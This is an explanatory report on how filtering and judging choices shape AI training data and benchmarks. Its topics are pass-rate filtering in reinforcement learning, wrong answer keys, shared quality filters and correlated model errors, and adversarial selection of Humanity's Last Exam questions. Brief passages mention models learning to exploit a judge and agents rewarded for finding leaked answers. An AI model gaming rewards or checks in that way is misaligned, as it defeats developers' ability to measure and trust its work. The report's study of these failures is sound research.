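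A modest bias could still matter in a large dataset. Suppose a judge compares 100,000 pairs of equally good answers, each with one answer from the judge's own model family. If the judge gives that family the extra 6.7 points, the family's answers win about 56,700 times and lose about 43,300 times. Training on these pairs would consistently push a model towards the family's style, for the same reason that tiny tendencies add up in logit-linear selection. This is an inference, because none of these self-preference studies trained a model on the judges' choices.

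### Choosing tasks by pass rate

In much of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The share of attempts that succeed is its pass rate. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*) / σ

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward for attempt *i*, *r̄* is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage *A*<sub>i</sub> more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all attempts succeed or all fail, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

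If the true pass rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − *p*<sup>n</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>.

| True pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, 8 attempts | Chance of a mixed group, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 83% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

Attempts take computing time, so developers usually test tasks beforehand and drop those unlikely to produce a mix of successes and failures. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes this as routine. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports keeping mathematics problems that a model solved one to four times in eight attempts. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports making five attempts at each problem and dropping those that the model never solved or solved more than 80% of the time.

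The pass rate can come from models other than the one being trained. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes choosing coding problems by the results of CodeLlama, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the abilities of these older models determined what a new one practised. A judge's preferences can also affect the pass rate. In *VeriGraph* (2026), an attempt at an open-ended task counts as a success if a judge scores it above a threshold.

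### Hard tasks, broken tasks and wrong answer keys

A model may fail every attempt at a task because the task is hard or because the task is broken, for example if a picture is missing or the answer key is wrong. The pass rate is zero either way. *HybridResearcher* (2026) discards both kinds of task as "too hard or unsolvable", while *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) uses the label "potentially noisy" for tasks that even its stronger model never solves.

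Suppose a pool consists of 500 broken tasks that no attempt can pass and 1,000 sound ones with a true pass rate of 5%. A filter that drops a task if all eight attempts fail removes all the broken tasks and about 663 sound ones, so more than half of the tasks it removes are sound. If the sound tasks had a pass rate of 1%, it would remove about 923 of them.

The filter can also keep a broken task. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15 but the answer key lists 12. In eight attempts, the model answers 15 five times and makes the mistake that leads to 12 three times. The recorded pass rate is 37.5%, which would pass the filters in both INTELLECT-2 and Motif. Each answer of 12 has an advantage of +1.29 by the formula above, and each answer of 15 has −0.77, so training makes the mistake more likely.

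Checking the key with a model can fail in the same way. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics, found wrong answers in its dataset and used gpt-oss-120b to solve the questions. A question was accepted if any solution matched the key, and questions that remained after earlier rounds got up to 16 new attempts. This saves hard questions that the model rarely solves, but it can also let wrong keys through. If the model made the key's mistake 5% of the time, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of 16 attempts matched the wrong key.

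Some developers keep tasks that the model never solves. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes sampling tasks evenly across pass rates from 0% to 80%, and for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) Nvidia dropped only tasks that the model always solved. *P1-VL* (2026), on a model for physics problems, notes that a pass rate of zero can mean that a question is difficult or malformed, and describes repairing such questions instead of discarding them.

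### What filtering by difficulty achieves

The INTELLECT-2 developers found that a 7-billion-parameter model's rewards barely rose when it was trained on the unfiltered problems, but improved significantly after filtering. Rewards on a filtered set don't measure general ability, though, and other comparisons show smaller differences. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports a gain from removing tasks with pass rates of 0% and 100%. Training only on the harder half of the remaining range gave an average test score of 60.7, against 59.4 for the easier half.

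*QUBRIC* (2026) compares three ranges of pass rates. Tasks with pass rates between 20% and 50% gave the best results on two of three tests, and those between 40% and 60% were best on the third. The hardest range, 10% to 30%, did worst overall, but it also contained fewer than half as many tasks, so difficulty may not be the reason.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. It describes a filter that chose among 24 candidate prompts using a second model's predictions of success. The filter helped in two settings where predicted success averaged below half. There it moved training towards easier prompts, and the share of groups in which every attempt failed dropped from 36% to 24% in one setting and from 39% to 27% in the other. It did not help in three settings where the average was above half. However, a later setting with an average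 below half also showed no significant gain.

Training a model only on tasks it hasn't solved can lower its accuracy. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026), a model learning to locate objects in images reached 61.7% accuracy after 500 steps of training on unsolved tasks, compared with 64.5% when the tasks were selected at random. Removing every easy task can also make training unstable. *MiMo* (2025) encountered this problem, so it put mastered problems in a separate pool and drew from that pool 10% of the time.

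### Checking and correcting the selection

Where possible, developers replace the judge with an automatic checker. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes programming tasks in which the model earns a reward only if its code passes every hidden test. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), training generally used checkable rewards before judges, to give the model less time to learn to exploit a judge.

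A checker can be wrong even though it does not judge writing style. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) gives examples of checkers that rewarded agents for finding leaked answers and rejected correct work because the reference answer was wrong. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that even a proof checker that works correctly will approve code that does not do what its author wanted if the program's specification is weak.

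For tasks without a checker, developers can combine judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Awuni and colleagues calculated that altering a panel's composition can change 18.5% of its decisions compared with a panel balanced across families.

Averaging judges' scores may not be the best way to combine them. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the average score of two judges, and it reached 0.307 on HealthBench, compared with 0.296 and 0.338 when they used each judge alone. They then took the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most and replaced their scores with the group's average, so that these answers had no effect on training. This raised the result to 0.347. Their best method, which also gave more weight to confident judges, reached 0.364, although GPT-4o mini both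 graded this test and served as one of the training judges. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain over the best single judge was only 0.6 points. Neutralizing disagreements also doesn't correct mistakes that both judges make.

Repeating the pass-rate filter during training accounts for the model's progress. If a task's pass rate rises from 1% to 20%, the chance that eight attempts include both passes and failures rises from 8% to 83%, but the model can benefit only if the developer has kept the task. Nvidia retested the tasks for Nemotron 3 Nano with the model's best checkpoint once progress slowed. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes refiltering between major stages, mainly to remove tasks that had become too easy. Refiltering doesn't correct a wrong answer key. If the model learns to give the key's wrong answer every time, the filter will remove the task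 as mastered.

Human review can find such errors and measure how often a judge makes them. *DKL* (2026) compared a Llama judge with people who had checked question-and-answer pairs about books. Keeping only pairs that the judge scored 10 out of 10 removed about 71% of those that people considered badly formed. The same rule removed 31% of all pairs across the two full sets. Developers would also need people to read a sample of the rejected pairs to learn how many good ones the rule removed.

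For pass-rate filters, reviewing 200 random tasks that the model never solved would estimate the share of broken ones to within about 7 percentage points. Reviewers should also check tasks that passed the filter, starting with those where the model's most common answer differs from the key. In the example above, this would flag the problem because the model answered 15 more often than 12.

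## Whether shared filters make different developers' models more alike

A filter's mistakes do more damage when many developers repeat them. If one developer's filter discards useful pages on a subject, people can still use a model from another developer who kept those pages. They lose that option if both developers used the same filter. Developers of open models clearly share filters, but it is much less certain that this makes their models fail in the same ways.

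### What developers reuse

Developers share filters most closely when they train on the same filtered text, as the OPEN-1B developers did with DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Zyphra, an AI company, merged those two corpora with two others to make Zyda-2. It removed duplicates across all four, then ran one of Nvidia's quality classifiers on the two that no model had yet filtered. A developer who trains on Zyda-2 therefore inherits the decisions of three classifiers. Nvidia has also published a guide to the Nemotron-CC pipeline, including its three classifiers, so that others can run it on their own data.

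Other developers reuse only FineWeb-Edu's prompt and give it to a different model. *Repetition over Diversity* used the prompt in its educational filter for German pages. Its developers chose Llama 3.3 to rate the pages because it averaged 71% on five benchmarks, compared with 58% for the Qwen and Gemma models they considered.

In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) adapted the same prompt for Hindi. They chose a Qwen model partly because its licence lets them redistribute the ratings. Their corpus also drew partly on a Hindi version of FineWeb-Edu, and their bilingual model trained on the English original.

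Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, had a Gemma model rate more than a million Romanian texts on FineWeb-Edu's five-point scale. They chose Gemma by comparing several models' ratings with reference scores for 100 texts. People had scored 50 of these. The other 50 were FineWeb-Edu pages translated into Romanian, with their original scores from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, so the choice of Gemma depended partly on that classifier's scores.

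| Corpus | Standard | Rating model | Texts rated | Classifier built on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Its own prompt | Llama 3 70B | 460,000 | Snowflake Arctic-embed |
| Nemotron-CC (two of its three classifiers) | Educational value, 0 to 5 | Mistral 8x22B and Nemotron-340B | The same 460,000 | Snowflake Arctic-embed |
| German | FineWeb-Edu's prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | 500,000 | Snowflake Arctic-embed 2.0 |
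| Hindi | Adapted from FineWeb-Edu's prompt | Qwen2.5 32B | 320,000 | Hindi-RoBERTa |
| Romanian | FineWeb-Edu's scale | Gemma 3 12B | Over 1 million | A BERT-type model |

Filters that share a standard can still select different kinds of text. Food and dining made up similar shares of the Romanian and English web text before filtering, but the Romanian filter increased that share and the English one reduced it. The filtered Romanian text also had much less science, mathematics and technology than the filtered English text. Some of this difference may come from the topic labels, because Negoiță and colleagues used a different labeling program for each language.

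Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report that the developers of two open models, EuroLLM and SmolLM3, used classifiers to select text, as Meta did for Llama 3. But developers who use the same type of filter may still use different filters, and commercial developers rarely disclose enough for outsiders to tell whether they share one. The clearest evidence of reuse therefore comes from open projects, whose models are mostly far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

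### Measuring shared losses

Researchers call the wide use of one algorithm for the same kind of decision "algorithmic monoculture". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied employers and lenders who screen applicants. They showed that employers can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same, more accurate algorithm than when each makes its own less accurate judgments. This can happen even without an unexpected change in conditions, which could make a shared algorithm fail everywhere at once.

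This result applies only partly to training data, because any number of developers can train on the same page, while an applicant hired by one employer is unavailable to the others. But a single error can still keep a kind of text out of every model, just as it can shut an applicant out of every job.

Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, will produce more similar outcomes. The proposed measure compares how often all of them fail the same case with how often they would if their failures were independent. For *k* filters that wrongly reject useful text, it is

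*H* = P(all *k* filters reject) / [P(filter 1 rejects) × … × P(filter *k* rejects)]

Suppose two developers each wrongly reject 20% of useful legal analysis. If their filters err independently, both reject the same document 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same filter, both reject it 20% of the time, and *H* is 5. Each developer loses a fifth of the text either way, so neither would notice the difference from its own data alone.

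Developers who share a rating model but train their own classifiers fall between these cases. Suppose the rating model's errors cause both developers to lose the same 10% of the documents, and each classifier independently rejects a ninth of the rest. Each developer still loses 20% of the documents, but 11.1% are now missing from both datasets.

| Relationship between the filters | Lost by each developer | Lost by both | *H* |
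|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 4% | 1 |
| Same rating model, separate classifiers | 20% | 11.1% | 2.8 |
| Same filter | 20% | 20% | 5 |

If five developers used independent filters that each wrongly rejected 20% of useful documents, only about 0.03% of those documents would be rejected by all five. If they shared one such filter, all five would lose the same 20%. But sharing can be the better choice if pooling effort produces a more accurate filter. Two developers sharing a filter that wrongly rejected only 3% of useful documents would both lose that 3%, which is less than the 4% that two independent filters with 20% error rates would both reject.

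In tests on standard datasets for studying algorithmic fairness, Bommasani found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. A shared filter acts through the training data, which had the more consistent effect. However, the decision-makers in those tests shared the data itself, while two developers can run the same filter on different web crawls.

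Using several rating models does not help if they all rate the same unrepresentative sample. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors that come from the sample from those that come from randomness in training. Retraining on the same sample can correct only the errors from randomness. In the paper's example, the shared sample includes no members of a small group, so every model trained on it may fail on that group.

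The same calculation applies to rated web pages. If one page in a million is of a certain kind, a random sample of *n* pages contains none with probability (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>. For the 460,000 pages rated for FineWeb-Edu, this is 63%. Reducing it to 1% would take about 4.6 million pages. Nvidia trained its two educational classifiers on the same 460,000 pages, so their training data would lack the same kinds of page, even though different models did the rating. A classifier may still judge a missing kind of page well if that kind resembles pages in the sample.

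### How far different filters overlap

Developers who build different filters may still discard the same text. Su and colleagues found a small overlap between the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers' selections, but it was larger than chance would produce. Across 13 snapshots, the DCLM classifier rated about 11% of the text highly. If the two classifiers were unrelated, it should have chosen about 11% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's selections, but it chose 22% on the snapshot used for the comparison. The comparison is approximate because the 11% is a share of tokens and the 22% is a share of documents.

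Joint rejections are much less informative for strict filters like these. The FineWeb-Edu classifier rated about 8% of the text highly. At these rates, unrelated classifiers would both reject about 82% of documents, and the overlap implies that these two both rejected about 83%. *H* is therefore about 1.01, and it could not have exceeded 1.09 even if one classifier had chosen only documents that the other also chose. When filters discard nearly everything, *H* stays close to 1 however similar they are. *H* is more useful when measured only on documents that people have judged worth keeping, but these counts cover all documents.

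The models that Su and colleagues trained on the two selections had similar average scores, but they may have failed different questions. On the MMLU knowledge test, one answered 44.6% of questions wrongly and the other 44.0%. The share that both answered wrongly could be anywhere from 0% to 44%, and would be about 20% if their errors were independent. Another test, Social IQA, suggests that the models did differ. It asks about everyday social situations, and the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 45.8%, while the one trained on DCLM's scored 33.9%, about the same as guessing. On the other nine tests, the two models scored within three points of each other.

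### Models that make the same mistakes

Studies of finished models find many shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

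| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice | Pairs above random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% | 100% |
| HELM | 60% | 33.3% | 97.5% |

Two Llama models on HELM gave the same answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong, which is unsurprising if one was built from the other. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

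Kim and colleagues used regression to find what predicts agreement. On HELM, predicted agreement rose by only 2 percentage points if both models came from the same company, but from 60% to 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, compared with 5 for the same increase in both models' accuracy. The researchers describe collecting model characteristics such as company, size, architecture and accuracy, but not training data or filters.

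They also simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably poor matches for the job, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap.

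Kim and colleagues cite two 2025 studies with similar findings. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* compared the probabilities that models assign to each answer, taking the models' accuracy into account, and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In the other study, models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

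### How much agreement to expect

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends largely on how much agreement one chooses to treat as normal. Their criticism is notable because Garg co-authored the study of correlated errors and Raghavan co-authored the original theory of monoculture.

The main problem is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of each. Both models are 60% accurate, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, they would both fail on 16% of the questions. But if their errors are independent only within each group, they both fail on 1% of the easy questions and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. *H* is then about 1.6, even though neither model's mistakes depend on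 the other's.

Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that model *j* responds correctly to item *i* as

P(correct) = Φ(*a*<sub>i</sub>*θ*<sub>j</sub> + *d*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *θ*<sub>j</sub> is the model's ability, *d*<sub>i</sub> reflects how easy the item is, *a*<sub>i</sub> is how strongly success depends on ability, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The researchers treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method allows for wrong answers that models are unusually likely to choose. They then measured the correlation between models' remaining errors.

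On data from the same two leaderboards, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared once the method adjusted for question difficulty. Some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The simplest interpretation is that models agree largely because the same questions are easy or hard for them.

A second experiment casts some doubt on that interpretation. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the models appeared almost unrelated because the method treated their shared failures as evidence that the questions were hard. As the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. The same happened with income-prediction models that the researchers had trained themselves, where they knew which ones were alike.

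They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For HELM, they concluded that it is impossible to tell from the data whether there is a monoculture. For Hugging Face, they found two clusters of models that matched the models' origins better than their strengths in different subjects, and they took this as evidence of some monoculture.

The choice of baseline matters especially when a filter is the suspected cause. Suppose every developer's filter removes most pages about one country's law, so all the models do badly on questions about it. If the baseline adjusts for difficulty, those questions would count as hard and the models would show little excess agreement, even though the filters had made the questions hard. Without that adjustment, the shared failures would count as excess agreement, but so would failures on questions that are hard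 for other reasons.

### Separating the filter from other causes

None of these studies shows that shared filters cause shared errors. Models from different companies may also make similar errors because their developers collected the same web pages, used similar architectures or trained on text from the same older models. Post-training could contribute too. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the code a model wrote was less varied than the code in its training data, and models trained on human feedback showed even less variety.

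*Deep Ignorance* and Rathi and Radford's experiments provide some indirect evidence. They showed that removing nearly all text on a subject leaves a model with little knowledge of it, so two developers who did this with the same filter would almost certainly produce models with the same gap. But a quality filter usually removes only part of the text on a subject, and developers add text from other sources. In Su and colleagues' experiments, 27% of the training text was a fixed mixture of code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia, which could supply facts missing from the filtered web pages.

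Two sets of experiments come close to a direct test. Su and colleagues trained models of the same size on data that different classifiers had selected from the same snapshots. *Repetition over Diversity* did much the same with German text, although each selection also had its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Both compared the models' accuracy but did not check whether the models failed the same questions.

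In a more direct experiment, researchers would randomly split a raw crawl into two halves that share no pages, to represent two developers' separate collections. They would run filters A and B on each half and train a model on each of the four selections, using the same architecture, tokenizer and number of tokens.

| Comparison | Pairs of models |
|---|---|
| Same filter, different pages | A1 with A2, B1 with B2 |
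| Different filters, different pages | A1 with B2, A2 with B1 |

The researchers would then count how often each pair chose the same wrong answer. If filters make models more alike, the pairs in the first row should agree more often. Every model appears once in each row and answers the same questions, so differences in accuracy and difficulty should nearly cancel if the two filters produce equally accurate models. Comparing the two rows with each other, instead of with a theoretical level of agreement, would avoid most of the dispute about baselines.

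The experiment would need several training runs for each selection, since models can differ by chance. It should also include questions on subjects that filter A mostly discards and filter B keeps. If shared filters cause shared errors, models trained with filter A should agree most on wrong answers in those subjects. The researchers could then repeat the test with filters that share only a prompt or only a rating model, to find out which kind of sharing matters.

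A first step that requires no new training would use the four models that Su and colleagues have already trained on text chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier, DCLM's classifier and Nvidia's two educational classifiers. The three educational classifiers share the same rated pages and embedding model, and DCLM's classifier uses neither. Nvidia could check whether their three models share more wrong answers with one another than with the DCLM model. With only one model for each classifier, a small difference might be due to chance, but a large one would justify the full experiment.

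## Test questions kept because current models fail them

How often models fail the same questions also matters for adversarial filtering, which keeps only test questions that chosen models fail. If all models fail the same questions, the resulting test is hard for all of them, but if they fail different ones, it is hardest for the models used for filtering.

Discarding the questions that one model answers correctly can make it score lower than an equally good model. Suppose that models A and B each answer 300 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and a developer discards the 300 that A gets right. Model A now scores 0% on the remaining 700. If whether B answers a question correctly is independent of whether A does, B gets about 90 of the discarded questions and 210 of the remaining ones right, so it still scores about 30%. If B gets 240 of the discarded questions right, it has only 60 correct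 answers left and scores about 9%.

### From SWAG to Adversarial NLI

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the early history of the method. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense from 2018, used one kind of model to write wrong answer options and another to remove items that were too easy. HellaSwag followed in 2019 with stronger filter models.

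In 2020 Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced AFLite, an algorithm that can filter any dataset whose examples have a fixed set of possible labels. A filter model first turns every example into an embedding. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of these embeddings, and each classifier predicts the labels of the examples outside its subset. The predictability of example *i* is

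*p*(*i*) = correct predictions for *i* / all predictions for *i*

In each round, AFLite removes the most predictable remaining examples, as long as their predictability score *p*(*i*) is at or above a threshold. It stops after a round that removes only a few.

Adversarial NLI (ANLI), also from 2020, relied on people instead of an algorithm. NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contributors wrote new examples, saw immediately whether a model labelled them correctly, and had an incentive to write ones it got wrong. The model was BERT-Large in the first round and the stronger RoBERTa-Large in the second and third.

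### Eighteen filter models on the same tests

Phang and colleagues tested whether the choice of filter model makes a test unfair. They took two NLI datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and Social IQA. They filtered each one separately with 18 models, adapting AFLite so that its classifiers learned from training examples rather than test questions. Then they trained fresh copies of the same 18 models on each task and ran all of them on all the filtered tests.

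Stronger filter models generally made the tests harder for every model. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest filter model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Filtering did the most harm to the scores of models built on the filter model. Phang and colleagues ranked the models on each full test, then on the version filtered by each model's own base model. None rose, and all dropped several places except the weakest, which were already at the bottom. Chance alone would have moved some of the mid-ranked models up.

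Rankings also shifted among models unrelated to the filter. This was worst on MNLI and SNLI, where filtering with strong models left all scores between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places. On Cosmos QA and Social IQA, where scores stayed further above chance, the better models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining questions may be so hard that most models are guessing, which adds noise. Either way, the scores are less useful to a developer who wants to rank models.

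They also checked how well human labellers agreed on the examples that survived. In MNLI and SNLI, five people had labelled each test example, and the datasets' developers had accepted it if at least three agreed. With every filter model, the examples that AFLite removed in its first round had high agreement. Among the examples that it kept, agreement fell as the filter model became stronger. Some of these examples may be hard, some ambiguous and some mislabelled, and the researchers could not tell how many there were of each. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several filter models might reduce the penalty for any one of them, but it would not help with disputed examples, because filtering with any of the models favoured those.

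ANLI showed a similar penalty. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds that contributors had written to fool it. Most other models scored at about chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. There were too few datasets of this kind for a firm conclusion, and the 18 models were small by present standards, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The same numbers may not hold for today's models, but the mechanism does not depend on size.

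### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) applied ANLI's approach to expert knowledge. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a training data company, collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. About 41% of the final questions are in mathematics, and 24% are multiple choice.

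Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had to test each question on leading models before submitting it. The paper lists six models, four of them made by OpenAI. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, while o1-mini and o1-preview attempted only those without images. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question went forward only if the models did no better than guessing.

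*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, gives the numbers at each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to submit a question | Over 70,000 |
| Questions that stumped the models | About 13,000 |
| Candidates after the first round of expert review | 6,000 |
| Final public questions | 2,500 |

The organisers also kept a private set of questions to detect models that had learned the public ones. The reviewers all had graduate degrees in their fields, but according to Phan and colleagues, they did not have to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. That is very little time for a question meant to challenge a specialist.

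The organisers also used models in a later round of selection. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page for *Humanity's Last Exam*, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it. People then reviewed these questions and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

### The first scores

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the first models' low scores were partly by design, because the organisers tried to remove every question existing models could answer. The scores below come from the peer-reviewed version.

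| Model | Part in the filtering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Filter model | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Filter model | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Filter model | 4.6% |
| o1 | Filter model | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | None | 8.5% (text-only questions) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None, released later | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None, released later | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | None, released later | 25.3% |

The filter models scored above zero because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. A model that solves a question half the time has a 50% chance of failing it during filtering. If the question is kept, the model still has a 50% chance of solving it in the test. Models also guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. The paper therefore warns against treating small changes in scores near zero as progress.

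DeepSeek R1 is the most useful comparison because it dates from about the same time as the filter models but wasn't used to filter questions. It scored almost the same as o1. If the two were about equally capable, R1 must have failed most of the questions that the filter models failed, like model B in the second case above. The filtering would then have made the test hard for that whole generation, not just for six models. But one model is weak evidence, and R1's score excludes the questions with images.

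The scores of the three later models are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored far above their predecessors, partly because they were better models and perhaps partly because nobody had selected the questions based on their mistakes. Their developers also had access to the public questions. Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 7.8%, so newer models did not always do well.

### Why wrong answer keys survive

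Like a pass-rate filter, adversarial filtering does not separate hard questions from those with wrong answer keys. Let *e* be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, *f* the chance that such a question stumps the models, and *s* the chance that a sound question does. The share of survivors with a wrong key is then

*e* × *f* / [*e* × *f* + (1 − *e*) × *s*]

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answer keys. Models fail 95% of these 50, since a model can match a wrong key only by making the same mistake, and 15% of the 950 sound questions. Keeping only the failed questions leaves 47.5 with wrong keys and 142.5 sound ones, which raises the share with wrong keys from 5% to 25%.

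These rates are invented, but they happen to let through 19% of submissions, about the same share as in HLE, where 13,000 of 70,000 attempts got through. The match is only weak evidence for the rates, because the attempts may include several versions of the same question.

The concentration gets worse as the filter models improve, because fewer sound questions can stump them while the wrong keys go on doing so.

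| Chance that a sound question stumps the models | Wrong keys among the survivors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 15% | 25% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 83% |

Expert review can reduce the share of flawed questions only if reviewers recognise wrong answer keys. If they reject flawed and sound questions at the same rate, the share stays at 25% however many they reject. To bring it down to 10%, they would have to approve flawed questions only a third as often as sound ones. That is hard for a reviewer who has five minutes to check a question outside their speciality.

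The prizes may also have raised the initial share of wrong answer keys. A contributor who makes an honest mistake in the solution sees that no model's answer matches it, and has good reason to take this as a sign that the question is a good one.

### What the audits found

FutureHouse, a non-profit that develops AI for scientific research, examined HLE's chemistry and biology questions in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it used human reviewers and AI analysis and found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading compared with the published literature. It then released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

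Some of those 29% may be correct, because HLE accepted questions based on unpublished research, and a new result can contradict older papers. Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper, which put the rate at which experts disagreed with the key at 15.4% for the whole benchmark and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. In some of these disagreements, the expert may be wrong rather than the key. Still, even the lowest of these figures is high for a test on which developers advertise gains of a few points.

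In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several leading models made eight attempts at each question as a further check. An internal panel of experts then made the decisions, approving 668 questions (27%) unchanged. Two separate teams of experts proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and the panel settled on final versions of 1,143 (46%). The other 689 (28%) remained unresolved.

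One of the revised questions concerns speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each token. The question asked what share of tokens would be accepted if the same model did both. The original answer key put it below 1, because drafting and checking use slightly different hardware routines that round differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, as the theory implies. A model that knew the theory would have failed the original question, and that failure would have helped the question get into the benchmark. The correction is open to argument, because the original contributor had a point about real hardware.

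The total of 1,143 overstates the number of errors that affect scores, because it includes questions whose only fault was in the worked solution, which graders do not use. For text-only questions, the scores Zhai and colleagues report can be used to estimate the share whose wording or answer they changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.04 points on these changed questions and by 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The calculation gives 26% for five of the seven models in their table, and 24% and 29% for the other two.

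This is very close to the quarter in the invented example but does not confirm it. Some of the changes only repaired faulty notation, and some of the 689 unresolved questions probably have wrong answer keys too. More importantly, nobody has audited the submissions that the models answered correctly. If a quarter of all submissions had been flawed from the start, keeping only the ones that models failed would not have raised the share of flawed questions.

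The same scores provide a rough test. A question that is easy for models can pass the filter if its answer key is wrong, but a sound question passes only if it is hard. Questions whose keys have been corrected should therefore be easier for models than the others. The last column below is an estimate that assumes the changed questions are 26% of the total.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected | Other questions (estimate) |
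|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
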